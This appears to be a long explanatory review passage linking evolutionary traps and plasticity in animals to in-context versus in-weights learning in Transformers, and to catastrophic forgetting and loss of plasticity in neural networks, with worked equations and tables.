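Neither darkness nor temperature explains the result. The matt black cloth was about as dark as the black plastic, and all the test surfaces were the same temperature. When the researchers held the black plastic upright, so that the light it reflected was no longer horizontally polarized, the mayflies ignored it.

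A road can polarize light more strongly than a creek, because ripples scatter the direction of polarization and light coming back up out of the water weakens it. Biologists call such an exaggerated version of a natural cue a *supernormal stimulus*, and Robertson and Hutto therefore class the road as a severe trap. However, Kriska and colleagues compared artificial surfaces with each other and did not give mayflies a controlled choice between asphalt and water. The claim that mayflies prefer the road rests on polarization measurements, and the road has other attractions, such as open sky and warmer air. There is more direct evidence of preference in dragonflies. Horváth and colleagues found that they were drawn to crude and waste oil even when suitable water was nearby.

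### Why a good cue makes a good trap

Signal detection theory treats a choice like the mayfly's as a matter of setting a threshold. Each surface produces a signal *x*, which varies from one surface to the next, and the insect lays its eggs if the signal is above the threshold, *x*<sub>T</sub>. The best threshold satisfies

$$\frac{P(x_T \mid \text{water})}{P(x_T \mid \text{ground})} = \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{C}{B}$$

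Here *p* is the share of surfaces that are water, *B* is the benefit of laying eggs on water rather than passing it by, and *C* is the loss from laying them on the ground. *Predicting behavioural responses to novel organisms* (Trimmer, Ehlman and Sih, 2017) uses the same rule for prey deciding whether to flee.

Suppose *B* and *C* are equal, the signals follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the average signal for ground is 0. The table gives the best threshold for three pasts.

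| Average signal from water | Share of surfaces that are water | Best threshold | Water accepted | Ground accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | 90% | −0.1 | 98% | 54% |
| 4 | 50% | 2.0 | 98% | 2% |

In the second row, most surfaces have been water, so the insect should accept even a weak signal. In the third, water and ground are easier to tell apart. The threshold is higher than in the first row but further below the average signal from water, so the insect rarely rejects water.

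If some roads produce the same signals as water, the insect in the first row accepts 84% of them, and the other two accept 98%. The insect in the third row, which used to make the fewest mistakes, is now among the easiest to fool. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the insect would then reject creeks as often as roads. It needs another cue that differs between creeks and roads.

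Trimmer and colleagues found something similar in a simulation of the opposite mistake, in which prey hide from harmless newcomers, such as tourists, that look like predators. The prey gained energy by feeding, lost it by hiding, and reproduced once they had stored enough. When the newcomers looked exactly like predators and appeared in just under a quarter of time periods, the prey's reproductive success fell by about 75%. Even with new thresholds suited to the changed conditions, it was still more than 60% below the original level. The newcomers killed nothing, but prey that had spent too long hiding ran low on energy and had to feed when real predators were about. The loss could be particularly large for prey that had been good at distinguishing safety from danger.

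The threshold rule assumes a single decision. It implies that prey should flee more readily where predators are common, but Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, show that the reverse can be true when an animal decides repeatedly. Where predators are always common, prey that flee now must make up the lost food later, when the danger is just as great, so they would get too little food if they fled at every sign of a predator. Even an insect that lays its eggs only once may face repeated decisions, because it may inspect many surfaces first. How dangerous an animal's past was is therefore an unreliable guide to its threshold, and so to which traps it will fall into.

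According to National Geographic (2013), Robertson and colleagues predict that a trap is more likely to work if it resembles a cue that animals relied on in the past, especially one they couldn't safely ignore. But *A Cognitive Perspective on Evolutionary Traps* argues that entirely new signals can also trap animals by appealing to hidden preferences that had no effect in the old environment.

### Accidents and deception

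Roads attract egg-laying mayflies by accident, whereas in mimicry one organism benefits from another's mistake. A cuckoo, for example, lays its egg in another bird's nest, and the host responds to the egg much as it would to its own and so raises the chick.

The two cases can look alike to the victim but develop differently. If mayflies evolved to recognize asphalt by its smell, the road would stay the same. If host birds evolved to reject eggs with the wrong markings, cuckoos whose eggs matched better would leave more offspring, and the deception would improve. A mimic's success also depends on how common it is. Suppose responding to the real thing gains *B* and responding to a fake loses *C*. The victim should keep responding as long as fakes make up less than

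$$\frac{B}{B+C}$$

of the things that give the signal. If a real flower is worth nine times what an insect loses by visiting a fake one, it should keep visiting until 90% are fakes. So mimics can be common if mistakes are cheap, but beyond that point their victims do better to ignore the signal. The number of roads doesn't depend on whether mayflies fall for them.

People also set evolutionary traps on purpose to control pests. Robertson and colleagues (2017) reviewed these traps and found them effective and highly specific to the target species.

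### Can learning get an animal out?

Introduced species can trap native ones. In *Introduced species as evolutionary traps* (2005), Schlaepfer, Sherman and colleagues discuss two ways the natives can adjust, by evolving and by learning. Whether learning helps depends on what happens to an individual after it makes the mistake.

Suppose a poisonous species arrives that looks like a predator's usual prey, and each one the predator eats has a 10% chance of killing it. A predator that never learns has a 12% chance of surviving 20 such meals. One that avoids the new prey after a single bad meal has a 90% chance of surviving, and one that needs three bad meals has a 73% chance. If each meal is 90% likely to be fatal, even the fastest learner has only a 10% chance. Learning helps most when the first bad meal rarely kills the predator but makes it ill soon enough to connect the illness with the food.

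Mayflies get no warning of the trap, because a female has already laid her eggs by the time they fail to hatch. *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* notes that an animal can respond to some traps only once in its life, so it has no chance to learn.

Avoiding something harmless can also prevent learning, because prey that run from every tourist don't find out what happens if they stay. But some animals do get used to people. Trimmer, Ehlman and Sih cite a study of hoatzins, a South American bird, in which older birds in areas with many tourists let people come closer before fleeing, but fewer chicks survived there.

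Learning can lead an animal into a trap if the early results are good. Manatees gather in winter in the warm water that power plants release, and may die when a plant stops releasing it. Until then, a manatee that learned from experience would have found the place comfortable every time. Kentish plovers had low reproductive success in an artificial habitat that was rich in food, so a plover that judged the habitat by how well it ate would have settled in a poor place to breed. Neither case is among the five that met Robertson and Hutto's criteria, but both show how, in a changed environment, food or warmth can reward a learner for choices that reduce its fitness.

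### When plastic responses point the wrong way

Evolution can free a population from a trap, but Schlaepfer and colleagues warn that the population may die out first. The preference that causes the trap may also fail to evolve. Mortier and Bonte (2020), in *Trapped by habitat choice*, selected spider mites for their choice of host plant for ten generations. The mites kept choosing cucumber over tomato, although that choice became maladaptive during the experiment.

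If the population survives, a harmful response could speed up its evolution. A plastic response that moves a trait away from its new optimum strengthens selection on that trait, whereas a helpful one weakens it, as in the hiding effect of learning. Ghalambor, Hoke and colleagues (2015), in *Non-adaptive plasticity potentiates rapid adaptive evolution of gene expression in nature*, tested this in Trinidadian guppies. They took fish from a stream with pike cichlids, which eat guppies, and put 38 females and 38 males into each of two streams without cichlids. A year later, after three or four generations, they collected descendants and bred them in the laboratory for two generations, alongside fish from the original stream and from a natural population that had long lived without cichlids. They raised some of the fish in water containing chemical cues from a cichlid, and siblings of those fish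 in water without the cues.

The researchers then measured gene activity in the fish's brains by counting RNA transcripts, the working copies of genes. Of 37,493 transcripts, 135 had changed in the same direction in both transplanted populations and in the natural cichlid-free one, which suggests that selection was responsible. In 120 of the 135 (89%), the original population's plastic response to the absence of predators was opposite to the evolved change.

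Two groups of critics disputed this inference in 2018. Mallard, Jakšić and Schlötterer argued that chance could produce the pattern. Let *P* and *A* be a transcript's level in the original population with and without predator cues, and *D* its level in the transplanted population without them. The plastic change is *A* − *P* and the evolved change is *D* − *A*, so a measurement of *A* that is too high by chance makes the first look larger and the second smaller. If the three values vary independently by the same amount, the correlation between the two changes is

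$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A-P,\;D-A)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(A-P)\,\mathrm{Var}(D-A)}} = \frac{-\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2} = -0.5$$

even if nothing has evolved. Picking out the transcripts with the largest differences between populations can make it stronger still. The correlation that Ghalambor and colleagues reported was −0.82.

The other critics, Van Gestel and Weissing (2018), pointed out in *Is plasticity caused by single genes?* that many transcripts could have changed for the same reason. Suppose a hormone that affects hundreds of genes is at 0 when predators are present. When predators are absent, it rises to 1.6 in the original fish but only to 1.3 in the transplanted fish. A gene that the hormone activates then has a plastic change of +1.6 and an evolved change of −0.3, and a gene that it suppresses has the same changes with the signs reversed. In their simulation of 500 such genes, 87% showed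 opposite changes, although the populations differed only in one hormone level, a difference that could have arisen by chance. The example also shows that an evolved change in the opposite direction can mean that the original response was too strong, rather than in the wrong direction.

Ghalambor and colleagues replied that they had compared their data with shuffled versions, which should show the same statistical artifact, and found a stronger pattern in the real data. Only 26 of the 400 settings in Mallard and colleagues' simulations met all four criteria for selection. Ghalambor and colleagues also argued that a single regulator would make the 135 transcripts rise and fall together, but few of them were strongly correlated. These arguments answer the simplest versions of both objections well. But the 135 transcripts aren't 135 independent pieces of evidence, and the researchers did not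 measure how any of them affected fitness.

The pattern may also be temporary. A later conference abstract, *Plasticity, homeostasis, and evolution across timescales*, reports that over longer periods in similar environments, the relationship between plastic and evolved changes in guppy brains was the reverse of that seen in the first few generations. The transplanted guppies also had an easier start than most animals in a trap, because their new streams had fewer predators. They could survive some unhelpful responses while selection corrected those responses, whereas mayflies that lay all their eggs on a road leave no offspring for selection to act on.

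## In-context and in-weights learning in Transformers: a test of the theory

Dunlap and Stephens varied stability and reliability separately in an experiment on 30 generations of flies. Ku and colleagues did much the same with small Transformers to find out when training favors in-context learning, in which a network answers from its prompt, and when it favors in-weights learning. Each Transformer took about half an hour to train, so they could run 273 combinations of settings three times each.

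### Two artificial environments

In the first task, the network predicts points on a wave:

$$f_t(x) = A_t \sin(x + \phi_t)$$

*A<sub>t</sub>* is the height of the wave at training step *t*, and φ<sub>*t*</sub> is its horizontal shift. The prompt gives ten points on the wave and asks for its value at an eleventh position. Adding random noise to the ten points makes the cues less reliable. A number α between 0 and 1 sets the stability:

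$$\theta_t = \alpha\,\theta_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{\theta}_t$$

Here θ<sub>*t*</sub> is the height and shift together, and θ̃<sub>*t*</sub> is a freshly drawn set of both values. The wave at each step is unrelated to the last when α is 0, and it never changes when α is 1.

The second task uses Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each character has a hidden label, 0 or 1. The prompt shows two characters with labels and then an unlabeled image of one of them, and the network must give its label. Each label in the prompt is correct with probability ρ, the reliability of the cues. From one training step to the next, each character keeps its label with probability γ. The researchers convert this to α = 2γ − 1, so that 0 again means labels change at random at every step and 1 means they never change.

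A network can solve either task by using the prompt or by storing the current wave or labels in its weights. To find out which it does, the researchers tested it with prompts that contradicted the current training environment, and calculated a preference score:

$$S = \frac{E_{\text{weights}}}{E_{\text{context}} + E_{\text{weights}}}$$

*E*<sub>context</sub> is the network's error relative to the answer the prompt implies, and *E*<sub>weights</sub> is its error relative to the correct answer in training. The score is near 1 when the network follows the context and near 0 when it follows its weights. Suppose a character's label in training is 1, the prompt labels it 0, and the network gives 0 a probability of 90%. The errors are negative logarithms of probabilities, so *E*<sub>context</sub> is 0.11, *E*<sub>weights</sub> is 2.30, and the score is 0.96. A score of 0.5 is ambiguous, because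 a network that has learned neither strategy and gives each label 50% would also get it.

### Stability and reliability

By the end of training, the networks mostly behaved as the biological theory predicts. Stable environments favored in-weights learning, and volatile environments with reliable cues favored in-context learning. (One sub-heading in the paper has the first result backwards, but the text and the abstract agree.)

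In the wave task, reliance on context dropped steeply as α rose, and near α = 1 the networks used their weights almost exclusively. In the character task, the reliability of the cues was the main influence until α reached about 0.95. An environment is stable, for this purpose, only if it changes slowly compared with the weights. At α = 0.95, a character keeps its label from one step to the next 97.5% of the time, so a label lasts only 40 steps on average. With 128 prompts per step spread over 1,623 characters, the network has to label a given character only about three times in 40 steps, which is probably too few for small weight changes to store the answer.

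The wave task is a less clean test of stability because raising α makes the waves more alike as well as slower to change. Under the formula for θ, the long-run variance of θ is (1 − α)/(1 + α) times its value when α is 0, so at α = 0.8 the standard deviation is a third as large. A network could then do fairly well by memorizing the average wave, without keeping up with the changes. The character task avoids this problem because each label is equally likely to be 0 or 1 over the long run at any α below 1.

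### The cost of acquiring a strategy

When the cues in the character task were perfectly reliable, the networks kept using the context even if the labels never changed. In the two-action model, *r* and *f* are both 1 in this case, so even the slightest penalty for learning should favor the fixed strategy. Ku and colleagues suggest that maintaining in-context learning may carry almost no penalty for a Transformer, or that the fixed strategy may be too hard to acquire. The first explanation is plausible because an animal has to find the energy its brain uses, whereas the training objective penalizes a network only for prediction errors, not for reading its context.

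The strategies appeared in a different order in each task. In a stable character task, the networks first relied on context and then shifted toward relying on their weights, a change the researchers compare to genetic assimilation. In the wave task with α = 0.8, they relied first on their weights and later on context, especially when the cues were very reliable.

The researchers explain this by the cost of acquiring each strategy. To answer from its weights, a network has to memorize 1,623 labels in the character task but only one curve in the wave task. To answer from context, it has to match two images and copy a label in the character task, while in the wave task it has to work out a curve from ten points. The researchers measured these costs by training networks in environments that strongly favored one strategy and adding up the errors over the whole of training. This sum is the *prequential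 codelength*:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid x_t;\, w_{t-1})$$

Each term is the error on example *t* of a network whose weights, *w*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, reflect only the earlier examples. The total error was lower for in-context learning on characters and for in-weights learning on waves. In each task, the strategy with the lower total appeared first.

This measure nearly restates the result, since a strategy that networks learn quickly on its own is likely to appear early when both are available. Directly changing how hard a strategy is to learn is a better test. When the researchers reduced the number of characters from 1,623 to 100, a network needed only about 1/26 as many examples to see them all, and the networks began with in-weights learning instead. They later switched to in-context learning, although 5% of the labels in the prompts were wrong and a character kept its label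 for 2,000 steps on average. One possible reason is that the training schedule shrank the weight updates over time, so the weights may no longer have kept up with even slow changes.

How quickly a network acquires in-context learning also depends on its design. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, a 2026 paper that also used Omniglot, found that in-context learning emerged earlier in a 4-layer network than in a standard 12-layer one.

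In the two-action model, the cost *c* lowers a learner's payoff throughout its life, so it affects which strategy is best. A cost of acquisition may only delay the best strategy's appearance. Researchers can tell the two apart only if they train for long enough, and the 50,000 steps in these runs may be too few.

### How in-context learning appears and fades

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, had already studied which kinds of data produce in-context learning. They trained networks on sequences of eight labeled Omniglot characters followed by another to identify. In-context learning emerged if the data were *bursty*, meaning that the same character appeared several times in a sequence, and if there were many different characters, each rare. It was stronger if a character's label varied between sequences.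 In terms of the biological theory, burstiness provides cues, changing labels reduce stability, and many rare characters make memorizing harder.

Networks that became better at one kind of learning usually became worse at the other. They could do both if a few characters were common and most were rare, with each character's frequency inversely proportional to its rank, roughly like words in natural languages. They then memorized the common characters and used the context for rare ones. Recurrent networks, an older design, didn't develop in-context learning when trained on the same data.

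Chan and colleagues trained for about 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained for up to 50 million steps and found that in-context learning peaked and then faded while the training error kept falling. It faded even though every training prompt contained enough information to answer from context. Wider networks lost it more slowly, but deeper ones did not reliably do so. In-context learning that seems permanent at one point in training can therefore disappear later, which weakens the evidence that it persists in a perfectly stable environment.

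Penalizing large weights, a method called L2 regularization, kept in-context learning from fading for as long as Singh and colleagues trained the models. In some of these runs, in-weights learning declined instead. They infer that storing the labels takes larger weights than copying them from the context. With this penalty, the fixed strategy is more burdensome to maintain than the plastic one, whereas biologists usually expect the opposite.

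*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) attributes the fading to a slowly learned solution that does better on the training data and gradually displaces one that works more widely. The variety of training tasks also matters. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), networks trained on few tasks memorized them from the start, those trained on a moderate number generalized at first but memorized later, and those trained on many often continued to generalize.

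The comparison with genetic assimilation fits only loosely. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that networks that had stopped learning from context still depended on part of the context. The networks had memorized each character's label but could produce it only if it appeared somewhere in the prompt, though it could be beside the wrong character. Waddington's selected flies, by contrast, could lose the crossvein without heat shock.

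The two strategies also shared parts of the network. The second layer did nearly the same job before and after the change, while the first layer's job changed. Networks learned to use in-context learning much more slowly when trained on data that only in-context learning could solve than on data that also allowed the memorizing strategy. Ku and colleagues ask whether early in-context learning speeds up in-weights learning, as in the Baldwin effect, whereas in this experiment the memorizing strategy helped in-context learning emerge.

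In-context learning lasted when the prompt contained an exact copy of the image to identify, instead of a different drawing of the same character. This suggests that it had faded because matching different drawings was slightly less accurate than memory, not because maintaining it took a lot of resources.

### Evidence from language models

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested similar ideas with text in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*. They trained an eight-layer Transformer on biographies of 50,000 invented people and then gave it prompts that contradicted what it had learned. When every training document repeated its facts accurately, the network consistently followed the prompt. When 1% of the facts in the first mention were wrong, the network followed the prompt early in training but came to rely on its weights as its recall improved. The two-action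 model predicts this, because copying from the context was right at most 99% of the time, so memory became the better guide once its accuracy exceeded that.

The network also became worse at using information in its context about people who were not in its training data, for whom its weights were no help. Its accuracy on them ended at 31.5%. When a few people appeared in the training data very often and most appeared rarely, this accuracy ended at 84.0%, probably because the context remained useful for the rare people.

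Kim and colleagues then examined language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. During initial training, all of them shifted from following the prompt to following stored knowledge, and the larger models shifted further. But the largest one could still use the prompt well when the information was new to it, so it had come to favor stored knowledge without losing that ability.

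Further training on following instructions reversed that preference. Before it, the Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights gave the stored answer in 87% of conflicts and the prompt's answer in 5%. Afterward, it gave the stored answer in 18% and the prompt's answer in 78%. A late stage of training can therefore undo a preference that built up over a much longer stage. Before the further training, a test that used only conflicting prompts would have missed the model's ability to answer from the prompt.

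Newer models switch repeatedly between following examples in the prompt and following what they have memorized, rather than shifting steadily toward one. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, gave models examples with reversed labels, such as favorable film reviews marked "negative", and checked whether they continued the reversal. The switching persisted even after training on trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), and it could be abrupt. In a related test, a model had to solve a sum after examples whose answers happened to run 1, 2, 3. OLMo3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, got 81% right after 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion, and almost 82% after 2.21 trillion.

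In the test by Wen and colleagues, larger models followed the reversed labels more often, while larger Pythia models followed the context less. The strength of the evidence in the context may explain the difference. The Pythia test contradicted individual facts, whereas Wen and colleagues gave 24 to 100 examples of the same reversal, and enough consistent examples should outweigh even a strong memory.

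In-context learning can persist in large models. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tracked the ability to find a label in the context by the class of item that the label belongs to. A 7-billion-weight version of OLMo-2 had this ability after training on 630 billion tokens and still had it after 3.9 trillion, but a 1-billion-weight version never acquired it.

*MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) also provides indirect evidence about stability. It compared how six language models handle facts that change, such as who is president, and facts that don't. The models' confidence differed between the two kinds of fact, as did the way they updated them. This is consistent with the theory, but changeable facts also appear in training data with several different answers, which could by itself lower a model's confidence.

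Learning to use more context may also weaken other abilities. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) found that training with longer contexts improved models up to a point, after which they became worse at tasks such as answering questions without reference material. This looks more like a cost of plasticity than anything in the small-network experiments does.

### From selection to gradient descent

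Ku and colleagues used four-layer networks and tasks in which a single number could describe the environment's stability. By contrast, ordinary text contains many regularities that change at different rates, from grammar to the names of officeholders, so a language model can store some in its weights and take others from context. Whether in-context learning fades or lasts on Omniglot therefore cannot predict what a large model will do.

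The networks also adapted by gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce error, rather than by selection among random variants. Ku and colleagues claim only that the two processes respond similarly to the predictability of the environment. Their networks didn't compete or reproduce, so the experiments can't test bet-hedging or whether fixed strategies can exploit learners.

The networks also received their examples without giving anything up, whereas a foraging animal loses food and time while gaining experience. In the simulations by Eliassen and colleagues, this loss determined whether learning was worthwhile. A Transformer that had to use part of its prompts to explore before it could answer would be a closer counterpart, and it might rely on its weights under conditions where these networks relied on context.

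## The stability-plasticity dilemma in neural networks

The small Transformers that Ku and colleagues studied kept updating their weights as their environment changed, but developers usually stop updating a language model's weights before releasing it. If they simply continued training it on new data, the model could lose skills it already had and could eventually become worse at learning new ones.

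A brain or neural network needs plasticity to take in new knowledge and stability to keep what it already knows. *The stability-plasticity dilemma* (Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin, 2013) describes these needs as two ends of a continuum. In this research, plasticity means a network's ability to learn by changing its weights. Ku and colleagues instead compare weight changes to genetic evolution.

### How learning one task damages another

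Suppose a tiny network sets how much to water a garden. Its first input, *x*<sub>1</sub>, is 1 when the soil is dry, and its second, *x*<sub>2</sub>, is 1 when rain is forecast. Its output is *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, and both weights start at 0.

In task A, the soil is dry, no rain is forecast, and the right output is 1. Training raises *w*<sub>1</sub> to 1 and leaves *w*<sub>2</sub> at 0, because the second weight has no effect when *x*<sub>2</sub> is 0. In task B, the soil is dry but rain is forecast, and the right output is 0. The network initially outputs 1, so gradient descent lowers both weights equally, to 0.5 and −0.5, which brings the output to 0. But on dry days with no rain forecast, the network now outputs 0.5, which gives the garden only half the water it needs.

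Weights of 1 and −1 would have solved both tasks, but 0.5 and −0.5 fit task B's data equally well. Researchers call this kind of damage *catastrophic forgetting*. Ordinary training largely avoids it by mixing examples of every task, so each update has to suit all of them.

A network with *loss of plasticity* can no longer learn new tasks well, which is a different problem from forgetting. Researchers detect forgetting by testing the network on old tasks after it has learned new ones, and loss of plasticity by testing it on each new task just after training on that task.

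### Two thousand tasks from ImageNet

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained a neural network on a long series of tasks made from ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. In each task, the network learned to tell two kinds of image apart, such as cats and houses. It went through 1,200 training images 250 times, and the researchers then tested it on 200 new images of the same two kinds. Before each new task, they reset the weights leading to the network's two outputs and kept the rest.

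The networks got up to 88% right on early tasks but did much worse by the 2,000th. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reported a fall from 89% to 77%, which is about how well a linear network, with no hidden layers, does. The later tasks were no harder on average, and each test covered only the current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs could not lower the score.

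The researchers found the same problem in a larger network that learned 100 kinds of image, five at a time. They kept training it on the old kinds to separate loss of plasticity from forgetting. At first the earlier training helped, but by the end the network was 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on the same images.

A network can lose plasticity even when its task stays the same. A simulated ant-like robot improved at walking for about 3 million steps and then got worse, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. The floor never changed, but a robot that learns by trial and error gets different training data whenever its behavior changes.

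### Why networks stop learning

Dohare and colleagues found that in networks that had lost plasticity, many units had become inactive, the weights had grown, and the units had become too similar to each other.

Many networks use units that output 0 whenever their total input is negative. If a unit's input is negative for every example, small changes to its incoming weights have no effect on the network's output, so gradient descent doesn't adjust them. Mermillod and colleagues explain a similar problem in older networks with S-shaped units. Training multiplies a unit's error by the slope of its response, which is *o*(1 − *o*) for an output of *o*. The slope is 0.25 at an output of 0.5 but about 0.01 at 0.99, so a unit whose output is near the wrong extreme changes very slowly. In their simulations, adding 0.1 to the slope removed the disadvantage of items introduced late in training.

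Large weights can also slow learning, because an update of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by 10% but a weight of 10 by only 0.1%. Similar units reduce the variety of features the network can use, since two units that always respond alike do little more than one.

To counter these changes, the researchers devised *continual backpropagation*. It is ordinary training, except that the algorithm occasionally resets a little-used unit. It keeps a running score of each unit's usefulness:

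$$u_i \leftarrow \eta\,u_i + (1-\eta)\,|h_i|\sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

Here *h<sub>i</sub>* is the unit's output, *w<sub>ik</sub>* is its weight to unit *k* in the next layer, and η is 0.99, so the score averages over many recent examples. A unit scores low if it is rarely active or if its outgoing weights are small. The algorithm gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to 0, so the new unit doesn't affect the network's output at first. It then protects the unit from another reset for a while. Resets are rare, and in the 100-class experiment a layer of 512 units had about one every 200 updates.

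Continual backpropagation prevented the loss of plasticity in both image experiments. A simple penalty on large weights also worked on the ImageNet tasks, while several popular training techniques, including dropout and the Adam optimizer, made the problem worse. Continual backpropagation resets units that contribute little, so its success shows that a network can sometimes regain plasticity without giving up much stability.

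### Loss of plasticity in language models

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for plasticity loss in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent individual tokens. They trained each model on 5 billion tokens of English, then Chinese, French and five other languages, and repeated the cycle with fresh text. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its errors fell, and discarded the copy.

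Every model eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The smallest two declined after the first cycle, while the 83-million-weight model improved until the seventh. The researchers estimated when the decline begins:

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \times P^{0.8269}$$

*P* is the number of weights and *T* is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by about 77%. The formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. These sizes are well outside the range the researchers tested, though the first prediction fits an earlier finding that billion-weight models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens. The changes were also small, as the largest model had improved by only a little over 1.5% before its decline.

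Three models trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages also declined, so switching between languages was not the cause. None of the proposed internal causes consistently matched the decline. In the 106-million-weight model, the weights shrank for twelve cycles after learning had begun to slow. The 12-million-weight model lost the most plasticity, but its share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle. These signs may be symptoms rather than causes, or different models may lose plasticity for different reasons. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite evidence that a stronger penalty on large weights helps language models stay plastic but increases errors during initial training.

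### Four ways to limit forgetting

One way to limit forgetting is to protect the weights that matter most for old tasks. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, call their version *elastic weight consolidation*. While the network learns task B, it minimizes

$$E(w) = E_B(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - a_i)^2$$

The first term is the error on task B. In the second, *w<sub>i</sub>* is a weight, *a<sub>i</sub>* is its value after task A, and *F<sub>i</sub>* estimates how sharply the error on task A rises if that weight changes. λ sets how much task A counts relative to task B. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its value after task A, and pulls harder on the weights that matter more to that task.

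In the garden example, task A never used the second weight, so *F*<sub>1</sub> is 1 and *F*<sub>2</sub> is 0. The table compares ways of learning task B, with half the squared error as the loss and λ = 2 for the equal penalty.

| Training on task B | Final weights | Output for task A (should be 1) | Output for task B (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Equal penalty on both weights | 0.75, −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
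| Elastic weight consolidation | 1, −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mixing in examples of task A | 1, −1 | 1 | 0 |

Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern when a network learned to read handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. Penalizing changes to all weights equally reduced forgetting but left too little freedom to learn the next task, while elastic weight consolidation let the network retain old tasks and learn new ones. It also let one network learn several Atari games in sequence, whereas a network with ordinary training could never play more than one.

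The protection reduces the network's freedom to learn. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, repeated the digit experiments and confirmed that the method greatly reduces forgetting, but also found that it makes learning new tasks slightly less efficient. *Life-long phishing attack detection using continual learning* reports that old skills become harder to preserve as tasks accumulate. The formula also treats each weight separately, so it can block a change to one weight even when a change to another would have offset it.

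A second remedy is *replay*, which mixes old examples into the new training data. As Kirkpatrick and colleagues point out, the stored data grows with the number of tasks. Someone adapting another developer's model may not have the original data. In *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients*, Cho, Chunara and Cha (2026) used only a few old examples and had a language model generate similar inputs and respond to them. They then used these inputs and responses to scale down updates that conflicted with the model's old behavior. This preserved more of that behavior than training on the same generated examples did.

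*Continual deep reinforcement learning with task-agnostic policy distillation* describes Progressive Networks, which add a new network for each task and connect it to the earlier ones. The earlier networks don't change, so the system forgets nothing, but it grows with each task.

Finally, a system can store what it learns outside the weights. *DYNA* (2026) puts new information in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, and never changes the language model. The model therefore can't forget, but it has to find and read the right information each time, and its underlying skills don't improve.

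### New methods for large language models

Several recent methods change how language models learn new material instead of protecting particular weights. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates answers it is given, with reinforcement learning, in which it tries its own answers and training strengthens those that succeed. They taught a model with 3 billion weights mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. When both methods performed equally well on the new task, the model forgot less with reinforcement learning. Its scores on unrelated tests barely fell with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning.

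The researchers traced the difference to how far training moved the model's answers from the original ones. They measured this distance on the new task with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

π<sub>0</sub>(*y*) and π(*y*) are the probabilities of answer *y* before and after training. Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, and a model gives the first 40% of the time, the second 10%, and a wrong one 50%. Training could make it 99% correct by raising both acceptable answers in proportion, to 79.2% and 19.8%, for a distance of about 1.6. Or it could teach the model to give the second answer 98.5% of the time and the first only 0.5%, for a distance of about 3.5. Both models are equally accurate, but the second has changed more. Reinforcement learning tends toward the first solution because it starts from answers the model already gives.

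This distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71% in the language models. In the small network, the researchers could calculate which correct answers required the least change. Supervised training on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning's advantage came from the answers the network learned to give, not from the training method itself.

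*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) used this principle to learn from worked examples. The same model acts as teacher and student. Only the teacher sees an example in its context, and training makes the student's responses more like the teacher's. Behavior that first depended on the context becomes available without it. This somewhat resembles genetic assimilation, although here training takes the place of selection.

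A 7-billion-weight model learned three skills in a row this way without getting worse at the earlier ones. It also answered 89% of questions about recent disasters entirely correctly, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning. But the method took about 2.5 times as much computation, and some loss of earlier abilities remained. The method did worse than supervised fine-tuning in a 3-billion-weight model, because that model learned too poorly from context to be a good teacher.

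*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results from a harder test. The researchers taught a 4-billion-weight model twenty invented facts, one at a time, and then asked it about the first nineteen. One such fact was that a certain metal melts when cooled.

| Training method | Correct answers about earlier facts |
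|---|---|
| Supervised, repeating each fact in two formats | 1% |
| Distillation on the teacher's answers | 13% |
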